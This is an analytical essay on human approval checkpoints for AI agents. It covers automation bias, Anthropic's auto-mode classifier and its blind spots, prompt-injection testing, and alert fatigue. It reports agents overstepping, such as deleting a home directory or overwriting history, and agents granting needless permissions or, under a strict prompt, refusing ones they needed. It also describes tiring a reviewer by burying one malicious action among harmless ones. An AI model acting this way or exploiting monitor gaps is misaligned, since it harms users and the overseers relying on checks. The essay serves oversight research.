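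Users' dislike of being forced to think may limit these steps in practice. When the advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On average, they rated the forcing steps only slightly lower than the simpler designs, a gap that could be due to chance. But people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly preferred the simpler designs, even though they gained the most from the forcing steps.

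Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered what-if questions, though users found the what-if questions more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who answered no extra questions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also reports five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. This supports including links to evidence in the ledger,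 provided they are quick to use.

Forcing steps can also become a habit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a box meant for their reasons. A finance manager also can't form a view on forty payments before seeing them. She could instead list once what would make her stop a payment, such as a new account, and have the software put matching payments at the top. That would take less effort each week than having to comment on every payment.

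### Time, expertise and the power to refuse

Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can observe its work, can control what it is allowed to do, and can intervene in time. They found that developers tend to focus on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of the agent's work.

Their fieldwork also shows how much expertise it can take to interpret that work. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked a plot of the leg positions, because he knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate. But if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the plot would still look plausible. A ledger might not reveal such errors either, because it would show which data went into a file but not whether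 the agent had shifted the labels or used one fly to stand for the group.

The fieldwork comes from one laboratory where researchers reviewed finished runs, so it can't show how often approvers miss errors in live requests. It does give employers a good reason to choose approvers who understand the work. Passi and Singh add that employers should decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and should count this responsibility as part of that person's job. Employers should also insist on access to logs and independent review when they buy the product.

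Mitchell and colleagues recommend several changes to working arrangements:

- Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, while shifts and compulsory breaks limit how long anyone reviews without rest.
- Separation of roles means that the approver doesn't benefit from the action going ahead. At the payments company, the person who needs the packaging delivered shouldn't approve the supplier's payment.
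- Incentives should reward careful review, which means dropping targets for the number of requests someone gets through.

They point out that some of these measures, including breaks, rotation and separation of roles, still work when an approver's judgement is failing. Someone too tired to notice row 27 may also not realise that they need a break.

Some evidence for incentives comes from aviation. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in recruitment, describes flight-simulator experiments in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias. But crews were as prone to it as people deciding alone, so adding a second approver may not help much if both look at the same summary. These experiments didn't involve AI agents, however. Someone who uses an agent to manage their own bank account can't separate roles, so they have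 to rely on the interface.

### What only the agent knows

A serious objection is that no interface can supply what only the agent knows. Suppose the agent considered holding the £18,600 until someone had phoned the supplier, but decided against it because the supplier had complained about late payments. The manager would want to know about the agent's doubts and the safer alternative, but a record of its tool calls would show neither.

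Supporters can reply that she doesn't need the agent's doubts if she has the facts behind them. A screen that shows a two-day-old account and no record of a phone call gives her enough reason to stop the payment herself.

The screen can also include the agent's comments in a separate box that warns the reader not to rely on them. Kodathala and colleagues measured the risk of this with a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote. When the trusted card included the agent's comments, 54% of attacks succeeded, the same as with a card the agent had written itself. Without the comments, 5% succeeded. The 15 language models made almost the same decisions with and without the comments. Nobody knows whether a human approver would behave more like the simulated approver or the language models.

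A safer design might let the agent add warnings but not reassurance. The agent could mark a payment as doubtful and name an alternative it had rejected, but it couldn't write "all matched to invoices" above the table. A false warning usually leads only to a phone call, while the company could lose £18,600 through false reassurance. The company would still have to limit the number of warnings.

This doesn't help with a doubt that the agent keeps to itself. Supporters of interface safeguards can therefore accept that agents have a duty to disclose their doubts, as long as the approver gets the basic facts even when an agent fails to do so. If the agent says nothing about row 27, the screen should still show that the account is new.

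## The case for replacing most approvals with automated checks

A screen that shows the new account in row 27 helps only if the finance manager reads it. If software can detect that the account is new, it could also hold the payment, leaving her one question to answer instead of forty. Supporters of the third view of approval checkpoints reason this way. They think routine approvals protect very little, so they would let software handle them and save people's attention for a few large decisions, such as whether a plan is sensible or whether to pay an account nobody has checked.

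### Why routine approvals may protect very little

When nearly every request is harmless, approvals take time and catch little, but the company still believes it has a safeguard. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes the result as a gap between policy and practice, because an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than the policy specifies. An automated check at least shows how much the agent does on its own.

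Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic infers that many people click through the small requests and think about the large ones.

Neither figure proves this by itself. If 97% of the commands were fine, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably were fine. Users also ordinarily reject some plans as they work out what to do, and a rejected plan may only have needed another draft.

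For many people, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check at all. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative.

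### How auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewing model, a classifier, decides.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because version control lets the user undo those edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the classifier. Auto mode also ignores any user rule broad enough to allow almost any command.

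The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools so that instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier. Kodathala and colleagues also distrusted the agent's account, so they built approval cards from the actual call.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where it reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also clears some actions that the first was right to flag.

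An action has to fall within what the user authorised, which is a stricter test than whether it serves the user's goal. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't authorised it to delete every matching branch on a shared server, since they may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the reason to Claude, which has instructions to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask. Auto mode blocks a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outsider, even if the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

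A classifier built this way would do poorly on the forty payments. It would receive the manager's instruction to pay this week's invoices and the forty account numbers, but not what the agent had read in the supplier database. Row 27 would look like every other row, so the classifier would have to pass or block all forty. A simple rule that compares each account number with the last one the company paid would do much better. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claude cancels a job the user never named, its classifier similarly can't determine whether Claude looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied the classifier with some facts, such as whether a code repository is public.

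### The August 2026 evidence

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

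Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same however long the session ran.

The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding an inattentive approver to an automated check may add work without much extra protection.

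Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

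Two outside firms tested the system. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks Anthropic had no access to. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every permission check off. Nearly all the resistance in that test came from the models themselves, so it provides very little evidence about the classifier.

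### How far this evidence reaches

The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have looked less carefully than a developer guarding her own company's database would. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the testers had equally little at stake at the start and at the end. Part of the decline could still reflect which testers reached fifty prompts, if those who clicked fastest saw the most prompts.

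Anthropic compared auto mode with ordinary prompts rather than well-designed ones. The design seems to matter, since people in the ledger experiment by Hossain and colleagues refused far more unsafe requests with the ledger than with a conventional prompt. The August experiment is strong evidence against asking people about every command, but it doesn't show that asking them a few well-prepared questions a day would fail.

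Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in the experiment, which a fair comparison would need. The 0.4% figure from its own staff's work suggests that auto mode rarely stops them, but that figure comes from different users and an earlier version of auto mode.

The flagged sessions are a selected sample. Suppose the safety systems flag a session whenever Claude attempts something dangerous, even if the classifier then blocks it. Auto mode would then have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its harm rate would look low for that reason alone. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A better comparison would assign people to a mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

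Anthropic sells Claude Code and commissioned the outside tests, and the same announcement says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want others to repeat the tests. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, also wants this in a post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to install an innocent-looking package that steals data. He would rather run agents without access to anything they could do serious harm with.

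The classifier did worse in an earlier test by Anthropic than in the August one. Anthropic staff collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. The sample is small, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger and misjudged whether the user had authorised it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who actually reads every request.

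Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its *Choose a permission mode* warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Claude Code keeps manual approval as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. But the August figures all come from Claude Code, and programming mistakes are unusually easy to catch and reverse because developers can run tests, compare versions and undo most changes. People who use Claude to send email or manage bookings often can't do this, and a classifier that is good at recognising dangerous shell commands may be worse at recognising a tactless message to a client.

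### Watching instead of approving

Supporters of automated checks expect people to keep supervising agents, but in a different way, and some evidence suggests that experienced users already do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than fifty Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions also rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), which suggests that experienced users still cared what the agent did.

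Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who supervises. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions mostly keep the work on course and don't show that users would notice a dangerous action in time.

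*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, shows that most correction comes later still. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked, but they objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. Late correction suits code, which a developer can send back, but it would not help the finance manager, whose bank would have moved the £18,600 before she objected.

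The case for monitoring agents instead of approving each action depends on how many of their actions people can't undo. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, a company could require human approval for every irreversible action and still remove the great majority of approval prompts. Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because it says they add friction without necessarily adding safety.

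The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, supports combining approval at set points with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, because people can't approve every step of a long task. As an agent proves reliable, its deployer can relax the approval requirements. The report calls this graduated autonomy and says agents should earn wider autonomy rather than receive it by default.

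Auto mode only partly fits that description. Anthropic tested it before making it the default, so the system as a whole has arguably earned its autonomy. But a new customer's first session now starts in auto mode, before there is any evidence of how the agent behaves with that customer's files, colleagues and habits. The Consensus also warns that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to check the oversight.

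### Predicting what a user would allow

Auto mode mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A more ambitious system would predict what each user wants. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried this for personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They argue that phone-style permission prompts don't suit agents, because an agent may need many pieces of information for one task and nobody can list them in advance.

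Researchers asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in imagined situations about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment. They then built a model that predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. With no history for a person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and decisions from one to four earlier requests raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

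An error rate of about one in seven is too high for releasing bank details, but a system could act on its confident predictions and ask about the rest. A more serious problem is that a model trained to match participants' answers will copy their mistakes, and participants often gave the assistant more access than it needed, or less. Even a model that perfectly predicts what a tired person would click only produces the same perfunctory approval faster.

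Leaving the decision to the agent doing the task looks worse. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to permission requests while operating a phone. In one case, an agent is setting a morning alarm when the clock app requests microphone access so that the user can stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without it, so the agent should refuse or ask the user. The experiment paired each of 67 tasks in five apps with one request the task needed and three it didn't, each in a separate run.

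| Model | Needless permissions granted | Needed permissions granted | Needless, with a step-by-step prompt | Needed, with a step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 95.5% | 1.5% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 74.2% | 0.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 16.2% |

The step-by-step prompt required the agent to name its task, name the permission and refuse anything not strictly necessary. This almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but the agents also refused most of the permissions they needed. A gentler prompt worked better with some models.

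The agents' decisions also changed with things that shouldn't matter, such as which task the agent was doing. In one comparison, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share music playlists, an odd request from a calendar. Qwen refused all ten times when it was playing music, but granted the request 13 out of 14 times when it was working in the calendar.

The experiment used older models and artificial pop-ups, so its rates probably don't describe current agents. It still gives a reason to separate the model working to finish the task from whatever grants permission, as auto mode does. The experiment didn't test whether this separation solves the problem.

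### What a person's yes does

Suppose a classifier caught every dangerous action and blocked nothing else. A person's approval would still do three things that the classifier couldn't.

Human approval gives permission. A classifier can judge whether an action falls within permission somebody has already given, but it has no authority of its own to extend that permission. Auto mode made most of its mistakes in judging what was already permitted. The finance manager can release the company's money because the company gave her that power. She could use it in advance, by letting software pay known accounts up to £5,000, and those payments would then rest on her standing decision. This works only if people know what they have handed over. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, found that Claude's "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an automated reviewer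 decide without telling the user. In one case, the reviewer approved the creation of a harmless email draft, although the user had asked to make that decision personally.

An approval can also express a preference, and there may be no right answer to predict until the person has decided. For example, the company might have to choose between holding the packaging supplier's payment, which risks annoying a supplier who has already complained, and phoning them now, which delays the other thirty-nine payments. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that only the user can settle some questions of preference or intent. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, it most often does so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and much less often to get approval for an action (11%). Yet auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying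 questions. Discouraging questions about what the user wants is harder to justify than removing safety prompts, because the classifier can't replace the user's answers.

Finally, a classifier can't answer for a decision as a person can, but supporters of automated checks reasonably reply that a manager who clicks by reflex only takes the blame when the system fails. Without her click to point to, the company has to look at who chose the software, set its limits and checked its errors. That is fairer to her, provided the company names someone to do those jobs. Some decisions will still need a person because the law requires one.

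If a rule held payments to new accounts, thirty-nine payments would go out and the manager would receive one request. She would have time to consider it, which is a large improvement. But the agent may still write that request, and if it leaves out that the account is new, she could consider the payment carefully and still approve it.

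## How the number, grouping and timing of requests affect what reviewers catch

If an agent's choices about the number, grouping and timing of its requests change what the finance manager catches, there is good reason to hold the agent, or whoever programs it, responsible for those choices. If they make little difference, the company should probably put its effort into automated checks instead. The evidence that the number of requests matters is fairly good, though most of it comes from medicine and web browsing. The evidence on grouping and timing is much thinner.

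### Overreliance starts early

People can rely too much on a machine long before it tires them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on this in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

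The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for the others. Overall accuracy can therefore improve even when people miss more of the unusual cases, which approval checkpoints exist to catch.

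Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Telling them that they must check every instruction, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, or giving them a partner made no significant difference to how many false instructions they followed. A line on the approval form asking the finance manager to review carefully therefore probably won't achieve much. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 2.59 of the six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

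Experience doesn't remove the problem either. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

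The first ten suggestions in that experiment were all correct, to give the system credibility. Twenty-six good payments before row 27 could have the same effect on the finance manager, but the experiment didn't vary the length of the opening run, so we can't tell how much it mattered. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, a far higher error rate than most companies would tolerate.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They made an effort and felt confident, but they missed defects that caused no visible trouble because they ran generic checks and didn't look for evidence that would have exposed those defects. Fewer requests would have given them more time, but they might have spent it on the same checks.

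### How many requests are too many?

The best evidence on how the number of requests affects reviewers comes from hospitals and clinics, where software constantly sends staff warnings and reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about 19% of them.

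Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six new reminders also didn't decline over the following months, as it should have if people simply grew used to them. Fatigue in these clinics seems to have come from how many reminders arrived at once and how many of those were repeats. On this account, forty near-identical payments would be a problem in one afternoon but probably not over a year. The Claude Code testers' refusals of dangerous commands did fall, from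 17% to 5%, but that decline happened within single sessions and couldn't be seen in monthly figures.

The study is a limited guide to approvals. It was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, and it didn't establish which reminders should have been accepted. One result also points the other way, since clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their other reminders. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study, based partly on self-reports, in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than ten.

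Evidence from web browsers is more encouraging. Records from spring and early summer 2013 cover more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malicious software, and Chrome users 23%. For warnings about insecure connections, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. People don't ignore every warning, and how often they do depends heavily on the warning.

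Some of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates may come from how often each one repeated a warning. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times, Chrome records nine click-throughs out of ten warnings (90%), while Firefox records one out of two (50%). Approval rates for agents have the same problem, since many products let users answer "yes, and don't ask again".

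Requiring more clicks seems to have had little effect, since 84% of Firefox users who made the first two of the three clicks needed to proceed past a warning also made the third. Redesigning a warning had a much larger effect. When Google changed Chrome's connection warning to visually promote the safe choice, the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points in a field experiment, and from 37% to 62% after release. People can click a prominent button without understanding the risk, so this is better evidence that design changes behaviour than that it improves judgement.

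### When people stop answering

Too many requests can also lead people to stop using the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks or weaknesses. In one report, an agent deleted a user's whole home directory because it mishandled a file named "~".

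User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had approved actions automatically, for example by switching on a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent run without prompts. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

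These figures don't measure how often reviews fail, because people post about disasters and seldom about routine successes. They also don't compare users who received many prompts with users who received few. They do show that some users give up the checkpoint beforehand, so a reviewer's lapse of attention isn't the only way to lose it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found evidence against simply having agents ask less. In the experiment, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For a third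 group, a model reviewed the actions.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most of the overreaching actions. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

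So the people with fewer prompts made worse decisions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that anything reaching them must be acceptable, but the experiment can't confirm this because the designs differed in several ways and Yan didn't test those differences separately. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. Still, the result suggests that an agent shouldn't treat a low number of requests as proof that it has protected the approver's attention.

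### A model of limited attention

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explains mathematically why asking a reviewer about every action might be less safe than asking about only some. A filter gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead without a prompt, and a reviewer decides on the rest. Lowering the threshold produces more requests, and each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

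Let ℓ be the number of requests the reviewer has handled, counting the current one, and C the number they can handle before they tire. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to request C. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%, where it stays. A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways: the filter may not ask about it, or a tired reviewer may approve it. If the filter lets M dangerous actions through without asking, the expected total is

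D = M + Σ (1 − r(ℓ))

where the sum covers every dangerous action that reaches the reviewer.

In an invented case, an agent takes 100 actions, every tenth one is dangerous, and the reviewer can handle 25 requests. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer is certain to catch the first two dangerous ones. The chance of missing the danger is then 10% at request 30, 30% at request 40, 50% at request 50, 70% at request 60 and 80% at each of the last four. On average, the reviewer misses 4.8 of the ten dangerous actions. The table compares this with two filters that send fewer requests.

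| Requests to the reviewer | Dangerous actions the filter lets through | Expected misses by the reviewer | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Asking 25 times is safest here because the filter lets only three dangerous actions through. If it let five through, asking about everything would be slightly safer.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to request approval for 64% of the actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Requesting approval for all 125 let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy was to request approval for 72%.

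The reviewer here is simulated. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The curve also assumes better reviewing than the Claude Code testers showed. With forty separate dialogs, the finance manager would have a 96% chance of catching row 27 under the model, whereas the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If real approvers start at the testers' level, about nine of the ten dangerous actions in the invented case would get through whether the agent asked 25 times or 100. Cutting the number of requests helps most when the approver would otherwise review well.

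The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, although a person might after a break. Every request tires it equally, but Ancker and colleagues found that repeated requests were especially likely to fail.

An attacker who controls an agent can tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, a danger that doesn't depend on the model's exact numbers. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that asked for approval of 26% of them prevented the attack until the attacker had added about 100. The harness could limit routine requests, which would protect the approver without relying on the agent's restraint.

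### Grouping related actions, and hiding one among them

Grouping reduces the number of requests, but it also changes what the approver is deciding. Suppose an agent needs approval to email a price list to customers. If it asks separately about the recipients, the text and the attachment, each might look fine. An approver who sees all three together might notice that the email would send wholesale prices to retail customers. Cases like this support Mitchell and colleagues' advice to present a logical unit of work as a whole.

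One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said doctors would appreciate a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because they spend so much of the day tracking results. The nearest evidence for agents is indirect. Claude Code users reject far more plans than single prompts, but plans differ from prompts in much more than grouping. Hossain and colleagues tested a ledger that linked related events, but its advantage over a plain log could have been due to chance.

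Zhong and colleagues built a system that groups file changes by session. It holds every change in a separate layer while the agent works, then shows the user the net result, such as files added, changed, renamed or deleted. The user can accept the result, discard it or leave it for later. Reading a password file can't be undone, so the system still asks about that kind of access immediately. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer decisions from the user. These figures don't measure whether a person would spot one bad change in the final list.

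Reviewers may miss a harmful request when the list is long and mostly harmless. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A finance manager reviewing forty payments, one of them bad, may be in a similar position, although searching a picture is different from reading a table.

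A mixed bundle can lead to a bad approval even when the approver is paying full attention. Suppose the manager notices the new account and thinks there is a 5% chance of fraud. The expected loss on £18,600 is then £930. If delaying a payment costs the company about £30 in late fees and phone calls, she should hold this one. But if she can only accept or refuse the whole batch of forty, refusing costs about £1,200. That is more than the expected loss from fraud, so she does better to approve, and a more careful manager would make the same choice.

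Letting the reviewer strike out a single row removes that problem and requires only a change to the approval form. It doesn't help her notice the row, though. For that, the agent or a rule has to identify which payments belong together. No published agent study has compared grouping related actions with mixing unrelated ones while keeping the actions and the information the same.

### When the request arrives

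Hospital staff complain about the timing of alerts as well as their number. In the interviews, people described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they opened a chart with a specific goal, and that updating the patient's resuscitation status wasn't a priority at that moment; the same alert might have been reasonable an hour later.

One experiment found no sign that interruptions make automation bias worse. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs in simulated cases with correct computer advice, incorrect advice or none. In simple cases, they followed false alerts 65.8% of the time without an interruption and 53.5% of the time with one. Incorrect advice also led them to overlook more prescribing errors, and the increase was 33.3% without interruptions and 24.5% with them. The students had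 no other work to finish, so the experiment can't rule out that a developer who gets an approval request in the middle of another task would do worse.

There is more evidence that deadlines affect what reviewers catch, though it is mostly self-reported. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners who use agents. One said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something. Another became less attentive as the requests grew familiar, and a third had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Interviews like these can explain why a finance manager might approve a batch of requests at 4:50 on a Friday, but they can't measure how much more she would have caught at noon.

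People who argue for better timing often cite a study of Israeli parole hearings as proof that tired people make worse decisions. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported on 1,112 rulings by experienced judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judges took a break to eat.

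But the order of the cases wasn't random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took this into account. Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would produce a similar decline without any fatigue. His simulations suggested that the effect was much smaller than it had seemed.

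Even if the judges were tired, refusing parole was their cautious option, so the study gives very little support to the idea that people approve more at the end of a session. A tired approver who refused everything would be a nuisance but would let no bad payments through. Anyone who studies agents' logs could also mistake a difference in the requests for reviewer fatigue, because dangerous or complicated actions may cluster at particular points in a task. Approvals in the last ten minutes may look careless only because the requests that arrive then are different.

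Reviewing an agent's actions at the end of a session lets the approver see them all together, and if software holds back the changes until then, the approver can still refuse them in time. But that is also when the approver is most likely to want to finish for the day. No published experiment has shown the same agent actions to some people during the work and to others at the end, so whether end-of-session review catches more problems remains an open question.

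### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would randomly assign approvers to different arrangements of the same agent actions, with the same wording and facts in each. One comparison would vary the number of requests by using a filter to clear some actions automatically. Another would group related actions for some people and mix them with unrelated ones for others. A third would vary whether requests arrive during a natural pause, in the middle of another task or in the last minutes before a deadline. Participants would do their own work over several weeks, and researchers would replace some requests with harmful ones that can't run.

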